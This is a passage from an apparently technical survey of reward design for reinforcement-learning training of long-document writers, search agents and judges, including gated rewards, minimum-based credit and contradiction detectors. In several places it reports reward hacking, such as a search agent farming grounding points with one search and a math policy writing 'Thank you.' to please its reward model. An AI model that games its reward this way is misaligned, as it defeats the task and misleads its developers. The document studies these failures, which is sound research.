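Adding a reward can also reduce performance on the main one, even when each reward is normalized separately. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for passing tests and a gated reward for length. When they added a reward for code that ran without errors, GDPO's error rate fell on all four benchmarks, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

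A long-document reward has similar imbalances. Length and headings are easy to get right and to check, while consistency across five sections is hard. If the reward is a plain sum of these scores, the policy has an incentive to perfect the headings first.

### A search agent that earned the wrong points

A more dramatic case comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about the author's own training runs that has the subtitle *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. This was an agent task with short answers, not document writing, but the reward was a weighted sum like those above:

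reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls

F1 measures how well the answer's words match those of the reference answer. Grounding measures how many of the answer's words appear in the passages the agent found. The three penalties are for making many searches, repeating searches and calling the search tool incorrectly.

At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly for about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question, which earns these points easily because a single search incurs little penalty, can't be redundant, and supplies passages to copy words from.

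The run collapsed at step 1,302, when the outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit wasn't the cause.

The book is inconsistent about the timing. In its text, the reward is still rising after step 1,302 while accuracy falls, but in its timeline, reward and accuracy have already diverged by step 1,000 and the training score collapses at step 1,302. The size of the drop in accuracy, from 26.8% to 19.9%, is also uncertain. Verma evaluated early checkpoints on only about 36 questions per dataset, and two larger evaluations of a later version of the agent gave averages for the same model that differed by more than that drop (30.8% and 23.1%).

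Verma's solution was a *correctness gate*:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms)

where σ is the sigmoid. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An agent can no longer collect points for grounding when its answer is wrong.

A good reason to prefer this smooth gate to a pass-or-fail one is that it gives partial credit, so an answer that is almost right earns more than one that is completely wrong. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter in policy-gradient training, which never differentiates the reward.

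The gate also switches off the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer gets 0 whether it made one search or ten. On questions that it nearly always gets wrong, the agent has no reason to avoid wasted searches.

According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the evidence is mostly descriptive. In a comparison of reward designs, the ungated sum avoided collapse but performed worse and declined, while a gate with a constant weight was the worst design tested. Verma gives no accuracy figures for these results, so they don't show how much the gate improved the agent.

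The same comparison suggests that dropping the extra components would not have helped. An agent trained on F1 alone made far too many searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The problem was how the components were added together.

Verma also tried normalizing the five components separately, using a method that shares GDPO's initials and much of its design. None of the four versions matched the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlations between the components: an agent that searches more tends to ground its answers better but score worse on cost, so the separate advantages partly cancel. Another likely reason is that equal normalization reduced the influence of F1, which the gate had deliberately put first. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against normalization itself, but it does suggest that equal influence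 is a poor choice when one component matters more than the rest.

### Training a judge with a gate

A similar failure occurred in Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, where the model in training was a judge instead of a writer. OpenReward compares two long answers, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

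R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, and R_tool is a score for choosing suitable search tools. The sign function leaves R_EM unchanged at 1 or 0, so the judge gets no reward for its choice of tools unless its answer is right.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the judge stopped using its tools and performed noticeably worse. When they removed the gate, it searched too much, both in training and afterwards. Keeping the gate and doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 didn't change performance significantly.

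The last result fits with the math experiments. Once a gate determines which component comes first, the exact weight of the second seems to matter less. However, the paper shows that the judge searches excessively without the gate but doesn't report its accuracy in that case, so it's unclear how many verdicts the extra searching made wrong.

Without a reward for tool use, Verma's agent searched constantly, while the OpenReward judge hardly searched at all. A behavior that no reward component covers can apparently become either very frequent or very rare.

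### Overall quality first

*ALaRM* reverses the order. Its gate is a general quality score, and a more specific quality such as factual accuracy provides the bonus:

reward = h, if h is below the threshold

reward = h + σ(a), if h is at or above it

where h is the general score and a is the score for the specific aspect. The researchers also adjust the weight of h. They set the threshold so that about 30% of the untrained policy's answers pass. The sigmoid makes the bonus positive, so crossing the threshold always pays.

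The researchers chose the aspect whose score agreed most often with the general score. They had the untrained policy write two answers to each question, one using the most probable token each time and one by random sampling, and counted how often the two scores disagreed about which answer was better. For question answering, they considered factual accuracy, relevance, completeness and length, and chose factual accuracy; for translation, they chose grammar.

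They tested the method on the same question-answering task that Wu, Hu and colleagues had used in 2023. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training reward | General score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General score only | 0.608 | 0.736 |
| Factual accuracy only | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.738 |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 0.752 |

The weighted sum was a compromise, while *ALaRM* had the highest general score and tied for the highest factual accuracy. ALaRM's advantage was less clear when GPT-3.5-turbo served as an independent judge. ALaRM won 54.0% of decided comparisons against the weighted-sum model, but that figure varied by about six points between runs. Against the model trained on factual accuracy alone, ALaRM won only 49.2%.

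The evidence for choosing aspects by agreement is also weak. Relevance disagreed with the general score more often than factual accuracy did, but using it as the bonus gave about the same average win rate when GPT-3.5-turbo judged the results (55.4%, compared with 54.7% for factual accuracy).

A consistency score is most useful when it disagrees with the general score, as it does for draft A. This selection method keeps only the aspects that agree with the general score, so it would tend to discard consistency. Even if it kept consistency, the bonus might be too small to matter. With scores from 0 to 1, the sigmoid turns 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.55 and 0.65, so draft B's lead of 0.4 on consistency shrinks to 0.1.

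### Credit for the weakest step

All these rules combine scores for different qualities of the same text, but the minimum can also combine scores for its successive parts. For mathematical reasoning, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum in place of the usual sum, which credits each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps.

Take rollout 2 of the trial report, whose five sections scored 9, 8, 9, 2 and 7. Measured from the midpoint of the scale, so that bad sections have negative scores, these become 4, 3, 4, −3 and 2:

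| Credit rule | Summary | Methods | Results | Discussion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of this section and later ones | 10 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Minimum | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

When rewards are summed, the bad Discussion only slightly reduces the Summary's credit, and the Summary gets the most credit partly because the most sections follow it. Under the minimum rule, the worst section determines the credit for itself and every section before it, and later sections get zero credit.

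In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth version that needs no other changes to the training program. It multiplies each reward r_i by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight = exp(−r_i / T) / [exp(−r₁ / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T)]

With a small constant T, such as the 0.1 they used, almost all the weight goes to the lowest reward. Draft A's scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would combine to 0.202, close to the minimum of 0.2.

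They wanted to stop the policy from learning to discuss problems without answering them. Their reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to wrong steps in the solution, so the sum rule made discussion more likely and solutions less likely. The minimum rule made every step of a wrong solution less likely, especially the first wrong one.

With the sum rule, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives the minimum rule's best average as 49.3, compared with 48.3 for rewarding only correct final answers. But the five published scores for the minimum rule average 48.3, so the two methods tied. On one benchmark, the minimum rule reached the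 same accuracy as final-answer rewards in about 30% as many steps.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the policy learned to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, because the reward model scored both highly. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3. Nearly all of that increase came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

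The minimum rule probably suits mathematics better than reports. One wrong step usually ruins a solution, and the steps that led to it should share some of the penalty. In a trial report, a bad Discussion doesn't ruin the Summary, yet the rule would discourage both equally.

Both rules also affect how many sections a policy learns to write. If section scores are positive, a sum rewards extra sections, such as a page of easy background. A minimum rewards fewer sections, because each one is another chance of a low score. If scores were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, the lowest of five would average 1.7 and the lowest of three 2.5. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues used an unsuitable baseline that penalized solutions with many steps, the policy learned to put everything into one enormous step. A fixed outline would prevent this, but a policy that plans its own sections could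 raise its reward by changing how many it writes.

### The price of a strict rule

Gates and minima stop a policy from trading consistency for style, but they also remove information. If a gate is pass-or-fail and every rollout in a group fails it, differences in the gated component don't affect training. This is more likely with long documents because they have more pairs of sections that might be inconsistent.

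For example, suppose each pair of sections has a 10% chance of containing a contradiction, independently of the others. A report with five sections has ten pairs and a 35% chance of containing no contradictions. In a group of eight such reports, at least one will almost always pass. A report with ten sections has 45 pairs and less than a 1% chance of passing. About 93% of groups would contain no passing report, and the policy would learn nothing about style from them.

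Verma warns that a gate can't shape a model's behavior if none of the model's outputs pass it, and recommends fine-tuning on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. For a report, partial credit could mean counting contradictions instead of requiring none, so that a report with one contradiction earns more than a report with six.

The minimum is less likely to leave a group without signal, but it ignores most of the scores. It is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest score may be low by mistake. If all five sections deserve a 7 and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, the minimum will be 6 in 97% of reports.

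A strict gate depends even more on the accuracy of its scorer. Suppose the training program gates the four rollouts' quality scores on consistency, so that rollout 1's score drops from 8 to 0 and the others keep their 7, 7 and 4. The advantages are then −1.57, +0.87, +0.87 and −0.17, so training discourages rollout 1 far more than rollout 4, whose writing is much worse.

That may be acceptable if the trial report really does contradict itself about the number of participants. But if Methods gives the number enrolled as 412 and Results gives the number screened as 421, there is no contradiction, and a detector that confuses the two would make training discourage the best of the four reports the most. If the detector instead misses a real contradiction, the gate has no effect, and rollout 1 gets the highest advantage in the group, as it did when the reward covered only writing quality.

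## Detecting contradictions between sections

Any reward or gate for consistency needs a detector, a program that reads a document and reports where its sections conflict. Its builder must first decide which differences count as conflicts, since many differences are harmless.

### What can conflict

A report can conflict with itself in at least five ways:

| Kind of conflict | Example in the trial report |
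|---|---|
| Facts and numbers | Methods gives 412 participants, Results gives 421 |
| Names and terms | The treated patients are "group A" in Methods and "group B" in Results |
| Time order | Enrollment closes in March, but a participant joins in May |
| Conclusions without support | The Conclusion calls the drug safe for children, but every participant was an adult |
| Promises not kept | Methods announces an analysis by age, which never appears |

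A conflict over numbers, names or times consists of two statements that can't both be true. Detectors that compare statements tend to miss unsupported conclusions, which may not contradict any particular sentence, and broken promises, which leave no second statement to compare because the promised passage is missing.

Benchmarks use finer divisions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a benchmark for long fiction with 19 types of error in five categories:

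| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Rules of the world, social norms, geography |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style |

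*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) uses six types of conflict in synthetic legal documents: time, number, issuing authority, procedure, policy reversal, and scope. In a scope conflict, one clause might apply a rule worldwide and another only in Asia.

The narrative and style category mostly covers weak coherence. A slapstick accident at a solemn funeral would count as an error of tone, even if it contradicted nothing in the story. Some evidence supports scoring coherence and consistency separately. In the stories that Li and colleagues tested, factual errors tended to occur alongside characterization errors (a correlation of 0.30) and setting errors (0.26), while style errors had almost no correlation with any other category.

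Legitimate change is harder to separate from conflict. A character can live in Oslo in chapter 2 and in Bergen in chapter 9 if she moves house in between. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, count a passage as inconsistent only if it meets three conditions:

1. An earlier passage establishes a fact or makes it unavoidable.
2. The new passage makes a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time.
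3. The text neither states nor clearly implies a change that reconciles the two.

The second condition keeps the test from wrongly flagging "412 people enrolled" and "421 people screened" as a contradiction. When three LLM judges applied the test to 120 interactive stories, their majority verdict matched human labels 85.7% of the time. Agreement was 82.0% when consistent and inconsistent cases were given equal weight.

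The test deliberately ignores missing information, so it doesn't count an unkept promise as a contradiction. ConStory-Bench would count it as an abandoned plot element. Fiction also contains deliberate contradictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) instructs one of its judges not to count quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams or figurative language as contradictions.

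### What each detector has to read

Detectors differ in how much text the model reads at a time, which affects both their cost and the conflicts they can find. These are approximate figures for a 5,000-word report with ten equal sections:

| Detector | Model calls | Words read |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the whole report | 1 | 5,000 |
| A judge compares every pair of sections | 45 | 45,000 |
| A model extracts claims from each section, and a rule compares them | 10 | 5,000 |
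| A model checks each new section against a running record of facts | 10 | 9,000 |

The last row assumes the record is a sixth as long as the text so far, as it was at the end of one 100,000-word story generated by Wan and Chen's system. It leaves out the compute needed to update the record. During training, these checks are repeated for every rollout, so comparing all pairs of sections within each report takes 360 calls for a group of eight reports.

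### A judge that reads everything

The simplest way to detect contradictions is to give a language model the whole document and ask whether the document contradicts itself. The model answers yes or no and, if yes, quotes the conflicting sentences. In principle, this method could find any kind of conflict, including a promise in one section that a later section doesn't keep.

Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar built the dataset ContraDoc in 2024 to test contradiction detection. It contains 449 documents that each have one planted contradictory sentence, and 442 clean documents. The planted sentences cover eight types of conflict: negation, number, content, opinion, emotion, relationship, cause, and disagreement with known facts about the world.

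Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested several ways of prompting models on ContraDoc. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Contradictory documents where it quoted the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
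| Majority vote over several answers | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| One answer, then self-review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |

Voting caught the largest share of contradictory documents but also flagged almost 30% of the clean ones. Self-review halved that rate but missed a third of the contradictory documents. With self-review, a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, caught only 26.7% of them.

The documents average 37.5 sentences, which is much shorter than a 5,000-word report. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of contradictory documents to get documents with two planted sentences. GPT-4o with voting flagged 87.8% of these but quoted both planted sentences in fewer than 5%. A judge can therefore be fairly good at detecting that a document has errors but poor at counting them, which matters if the reward depends on the count.

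The researchers also tried deleting the quoted sentences and asking again, until the model found nothing more. On the original ContraDoc documents, this raised the share of documents in which GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence from 53.6% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o also quoted more than six sentences per flagged document, and just as many in clean documents as in contradictory ones. A final filtering step cut the list to about two sentences but lowered the share to 57.1%.

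Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, can find contradictions across far longer texts. Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in generated stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. They told the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to look for errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, which always contained the later statement of each pair. The other statement could be up to 101,000 words earlier. The judge reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, and distance made no measurable difference. In an earlier test, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones.

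The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, as Wan and Chen point out, so the judge may do worse on subtler conflicts. When the researchers planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed, the judge also reported six of the pairs as contradictions of the type being tested. This rate isn't comparable with GPT-4o's on clean documents, but it shows that a judge's reports can be unreliable even if it finds nearly every planted conflict.

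### Comparing every pair of sections

Comparing sections two at a time keeps each input short and shows which sections conflict. With n sections, the judge reads each section n − 1 times and compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from ten sections to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

People seem to find contradictions easier to judge when they are shown statements in pairs. When Mantravadi and colleagues gave reviewers whole documents with planted contradictions, the reviewers noticed only 43% of them. Annotators who judged pairs of statements from the same document agreed 96% of the time. This suggests that the hard part is finding the two statements, although agreement isn't the same as accuracy.

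The main weakness is the number of opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose that two of the 45 pairs in a ten-section report really conflict, and that GPT-4o's rates with voting apply to each pair:

true alarms = 2 × 0.787 ≈ 1.6

false alarms = 43 × 0.297 ≈ 12.8

Only about one alarm in nine would be correct. With the self-review rates, there would be 1.3 true alarms and 6.2 false ones. Tan and colleagues measured these rates on whole documents, so the rates for pairs of sections could be higher or lower. But there are so many harmless pairs that, at the same detection rate, false alarms would outnumber true ones if the detector flagged more than 3.7% of them.

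A pass-or-fail gate needs an even lower false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless section pairs, independently of one another, it would reject 36% of consistent ten-section reports.

Asking a judge to confirm each alarm would help if its mistakes were independent from one check to the next. In the example, a second check with the same rates would leave 1.2 true alarms and 3.8 false ones. But the same model reading the same two sections will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

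Pairwise comparison also misses conflicts that involve three sections. Suppose Methods lists 412 participants in two groups, Results puts 200 in the drug group, and the Discussion puts 210 in the placebo group. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three can't all be true. The judge can also raise a false alarm when a third section explains an apparent conflict between the other two.

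Comparing sentences instead of sections makes each judgment simpler, but a 5,000-word report with 250 sentences has 31,125 pairs. Mantravadi and colleagues avoid comparing them all by using three stages:

1. A small model measures how similar the sentences are in meaning and keeps at most five matches for each.
2. A second model, trained to recognize whether one statement contradicts another, classifies the remaining pairs. It passes on those it labels as contradictions and those it is unsure about.
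3. GPT-4o judges whether both statements could be true. If it disagrees with the second model, the more confident verdict wins.

For the 250-sentence report, the similarity filter alone would reduce the comparisons to at most 1,250. But the detector also drops sentences of fewer than ten words. "The trial enrolled 412 participants" has five, so the detector would miss the contradiction in the trial report unless the number appeared in longer sentences.

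### Extracting claims and applying a rule

If developers know which facts must stay consistent across a report, a model can extract those facts from each section and an ordinary program can compare them. For the trial report, the model might fill in a short form for each section with the number enrolled, the main outcome and whether the drug worked. The program would then report a mismatch between 412 and 421. RadHiera, a method for training models to write radiology reports, applies this kind of rule to labels.

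The model reads each section only once, and the comparison takes almost no compute. The program gives the same result every time for the same extracted values, so errors come from the extraction or from the form. If the model enters the number screened in the field for the number enrolled, the rule will report a conflict that doesn't exist. The rule also can't detect a conflict over anything the form leaves out, such as the date enrollment closed.

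Li and colleagues use a more open-ended version called ConStory-Checker, which doesn't need a form. The language model o4-mini scans the story for each of the five error categories and extracts passages that might conflict. It then labels each pair of passages consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, the checker records both quotations, their positions and the reasoning. Because a language model makes the final comparison, this method is more flexible but less predictable than a fixed rule.

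To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of the errors and made 622 reports, so 88.4% were correct. It found about 60% of the planted errors in most categories but only 35% of those in narrative and style.

The checker did far better than two professional web novelists, though the paper gives their detection rate as 13.9% in a table and 17.1% in the text. The novelists were paid a dollar per story and worked through all 200 in two days, so their detection rate is weak evidence of what a careful editor could find.

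The 88.4% figure comes from stories with an average of five planted errors. In stories with fewer errors, a larger share of the reports would probably be wrong. The checker made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, although some of these may have been real errors.

### Keeping a running record

Before accepting a new section, a model can check it against a running record of the facts the document has established so far, instead of rereading everything. LongDPO's memory check, described earlier, works this way during training.

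Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, maintain such a record for interactive stories based on 100 films. After each new passage, a language model extracts the facts that have become true and those that no longer are. If it finds no conflict, the program adds the new facts and marks the outdated ones as inactive. If a character moves from Oslo to Bergen, for example, her old address stays in the record but no longer causes a conflict.

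The researchers also keep a list of commitments to catch some conflicts that comparing statements would miss. A commitment can be a condition that must remain true, an event that must come before another, or a goal that the story must reach. In a trial report, "analyze the results by age" could be a goal, and the detector would flag it if it were still unmet at the end.

Ma and colleagues check every apparent conflict a second time, because their judge sometimes raised false alarms. In a deliberately hostile test, they had another model play a character who tried to break the story's rules. GPT-5.2, the best narrator, avoided conflicts for 20 turns in only 42% of runs. Even rare false alarms would have lowered that figure, since wrongly confirming a conflict in 2% of turns would end a third of faultless runs by turn 20.

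A record helps only if it preserves facts exactly. Wan and Chen compared two kinds of memory for models that write novels chapter by chapter. One was a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. The other was a record with separate entries for characters, past events and open promises, which the model could update individually.

In one story, a magic stone sang in two early chapters. In the rewritten summary, the sound became humming and the stone had never sung for the hero. A later chapter had it sing "for the first time", contradicting the earlier scenes. In another story, the summary changed a character's birth year from 1961 to around 1963, and a later chapter gave her birth date as February 6, 1963. The structured record avoided both problems by keeping the original facts in separate entries.

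A structured record can also contain a mistake, which it then passes on to every later chapter. In another of the researchers' examples, the record caused an error that the summary avoided. A detector that relies on the record would have the same problem, as LongDPO's memory check does.

Access to the original text also matters. In stories of 20,000 words, removing the structured record raised the number of reported contradictions per 10,000 words from 8.35 to 9.40. Removing the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.79. A detector could likewise use the record to find a possible conflict, then check the original passage before reporting it.

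### Errors per 10,000 words

ConStory-Bench uses ConStory-Checker to measure how often models contradict themselves when asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some of its 2,000 prompts give only a basic idea, while others provide an opening to continue, a plot to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. Stories written from only a basic idea generally contain the most errors.

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues calculate an *error density*:

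density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A 5,000-word report with one contradiction has a density of 2. The benchmark calculates this for each story and then takes the average. These are some of the results for models from 2025:

| System | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
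| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |

LongWriter-Zero and SuperWriter, both trained specifically for long texts, had higher contradiction densities than Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. Neither was trained with a separate reward for consistency. LongWriter-Zero's stories were also more than twice as long as Qwen3-32B's.

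These numbers are more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how many errors their stories contain. The checker misses almost half of planted errors and may also report errors that aren't there. In its own test, it made 0.36 reports per story that didn't match a planted error, and 14 of the 21 systems in the benchmark had fewer reported errors per story than that.

The choice of judge also has a large effect. DOME, a system that writes stories using a database of facts, had a density of 1.03 in ConStory-Bench. When Wan and Chen ran it with newer writing models and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the density was 6.9 with one model and 9.6 with another. Newer models are unlikely to have made DOME that much worse, so the newer judge and revised instructions probably led to more reported contradictions.

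Within the benchmark, the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length. Errors also tended to follow a pattern. A story typically established a fact about a fifth to a quarter of the way through and contradicted it before or around the middle. These are the average distances between the two passages, as a share of the story's length:

| Type of error | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% |
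| Dates | 29.7% |
| A character's memory | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.8% |
| Names | 23.3% |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% |

In a ten-section report, a distance of 23.8% of the length between conflicting numbers spans more than two sections, so a detector that compares only neighboring sections would miss many conflicts. The real distances may be larger if the checker missed more of the widely separated conflicts than nearby ones.

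The writing model's uncertainty could indicate where a detector should check for errors. For two Qwen3 models, the average entropy of the next token was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the story as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest running a check whenever entropy rises above a threshold. This would take little compute, but a difference in averages doesn't show how many errors the threshold would catch or how many correct passages it would flag.

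### Undercounting in longer texts

Dividing by length makes texts comparable only if the judge finds the same share of errors in each. Wan and Chen found that this assumption fails for stories much longer than 10,000 words. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge whole stories written by an earlier version of their system from 20 prompts:

| Story length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Contradiction density | Error types reported per story | Error-type density |
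|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

Error-type density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, with no sign that the writing had improved. Part of this drop occurs because the measure counts each of the 19 error types at most once per story, so ten wrong dates count the same as one. But contradiction density, which counts every reported contradiction, also fell by 26%, apparently because the judge stopped listing errors when many still remained.

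If a training program used either density as a penalty, the policy could improve its reward by writing longer stories, because a longer story would have a lower measured density even if the real error rate stayed the same.

To solve this, the researchers use a *fixed window*. They insert a marker near the end of the story, leaving roughly 10,000 words after it. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, so it has a similar amount of text to search whatever the story's length. The researchers then divide the number of reports by the number of words in the window.

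With this method, density no longer fell steadily as stories grew longer. These are the contradictions reported per 10,000 words for the two kinds of memory:

| Writing model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewritten summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured record | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
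| GPT-5.6 Luna, rewritten summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured record | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.70 | 7.22 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two kinds of memory were about equally good at 10,000 words, but the structured record was clearly better at 100,000. A measure that undercounts errors in long texts could have hidden this difference.

The window also introduces distortion, because the formula divides the number of abandoned plot elements by the window's length even though they can come from anywhere in the story. For GPT-5.6 Luna with the structured record, these elements rose from 15% of all reported errors at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

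Leaving out the marker can also reduce the number of errors the judge finds. In an experiment with 20 stories of 10,000 words, the judge's instructions referred to a marker. When the marker was missing, the judge found about 38% of all the confirmed errors found with or without it. With a marker before the first chapter, the judge found about 91%, and its reports were about equally accurate in both cases.

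A single window at the end is enough to compare writing systems, but as a training reward it would miss contradictions that appear earlier. Moving the window through the whole text would fix this, but the judge would have to read more. For a 100,000-word story, it would read the first 10,000 words for the first window, the first 20,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 550,000.

A judge may also report the same contradiction several times. In Wan and Chen's test with planted contradictions, the judge reported each one under about four error types on average. A reward that subtracted a point for every report could therefore penalize one wrong number as heavily as four unrelated mistakes.

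## Using consistency between sections as a reward

In the few experiments that have rewarded consistency, sections agreed more often after training. The consistency reward's contribution to that improvement is less clear, because every experiment combined it with other rewards. The most detailed evidence comes from radiology, where the two sections that must agree are short and a classifier can reduce each to a list of diagnoses.

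### Diagnoses that must appear twice

A radiology report has a Findings section, which describes what the image shows, and an Impression section, which gives the conclusions. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) trains a model to write both and rewards it for drawing only conclusions that the Findings support.

A classifier reads each section and lists the diagnoses in it. If F is the list from the Findings and I is the list from the Impression, the reward is

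r_consist = 1, if every diagnosis in I is also in F

r_consist = 0, otherwise

Suppose the Findings list fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. An Impression that lists only the fluid gets a reward of 1. One that also lists a collapsed lung gets 0, the same as an Impression with five unsupported diagnoses.

The full reward is a plain sum:

r = r_syntax + r_clinical + r_imp + r_consist

The first two terms, r_syntax and r_clinical, form the base reward. r_syntax measures fluency and similarity in meaning, and r_clinical compares the medical terms in the whole generated report with those in a radiologist's report on the same image. The Impression reward, r_imp, compares the diagnoses in the two reports' Impressions. For each diagnosis c, it adds a weight w_c if both Impressions contain it and subtracts w_c if only one does. Dangerous conditions, such as a collapsed lung, have larger weights.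 r_consist is the only term that does not use the radiologist's report, because it compares sections of the generated report with each other.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, and then trained it with GRPO on four reports per case. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. "Consistency" is the score on the rule above, "diagnosis F1" measures how well the Impression's diagnoses match the radiologist's, and RadGraph compares medical terms and the relations between them:

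| Training | Consistency | Diagnosis F1 | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.747 | 0.332 | 0.241 |
| Base reward | 0.772 | 0.368 | 0.255 |
| Base and consistency rewards | 0.789 | 0.368 | 0.261 |
| Base and Impression rewards | 0.821 | 0.359 | 0.274 |
| All rewards | 0.851 | 0.394 | 0.282 |

Training with all the rewards cut the share of reports that broke the rule from 25.3% to 14.9%. The consistency reward accounts for a small part of this. When each was added to the base reward alone, the consistency reward raised the consistency score by 0.017 and the Impression reward raised it by 0.049. When the other reward was already in use, the gains were 0.030 and 0.062. Comparing one section with a correct answer therefore improved agreement more than rewarding agreement directly, probably because the Findings seldom support a wrong diagnosis, so removing it from the Impression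 also removes a conflict.

Surprisingly, adding the Impression reward, which is given for correct diagnoses, to the base reward lowered diagnosis F1 from 0.368 to 0.359. Adding the consistency reward as well raised it to 0.394, even though that reward doesn't depend on whether the diagnoses are correct. Du and colleagues conclude that the two rewards complement each other. That fits the numbers, but the paper gives no error margins, so some of the pattern could be chance.

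The trained model also scored higher for consistency than five existing systems. It beat the best of them by 0.075 on MIMIC-CXR, by only 0.017 and 0.009 on two other chest X-ray datasets, and by 0.030 on ultrasound scans of the neck arteries.

The consistency reward gives less information as the policy improves. If each report passes with probability 0.747, independently of the others, all four reports in a group pass 31% of the time, and the reward then can't distinguish between them. At 0.851, this happens 52% of the time. The real shares are probably higher, because reports on the same image tend to be alike.

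Rewards built on diagnosis labels can also make training unstable. *REVA-PO* (2026), another method for chest X-ray reports, tested a reward for matching the reference report's diagnosis labels, and the policy consistently collapsed early in training. The scores varied widely between reports on the same image. The researchers used a measure of word overlap instead. Du and colleagues kept their label-based rewards and report no collapse, perhaps because the base reward discouraged large changes in language and terminology.

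### What the rule lets through

The consistency score in the table uses the same rule as the reward. A policy that exploited a gap in the rule would therefore also get a better test result. The rule has several such gaps:

| Findings | Impression | Consistency reward | Other rewards that should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | No diagnosis | 1 | Impression |
| Collapsed lung and fluid | Fluid only | 1 | Impression |
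| Every diagnosis on the classifier's list | Any of them | 1 | Clinical |
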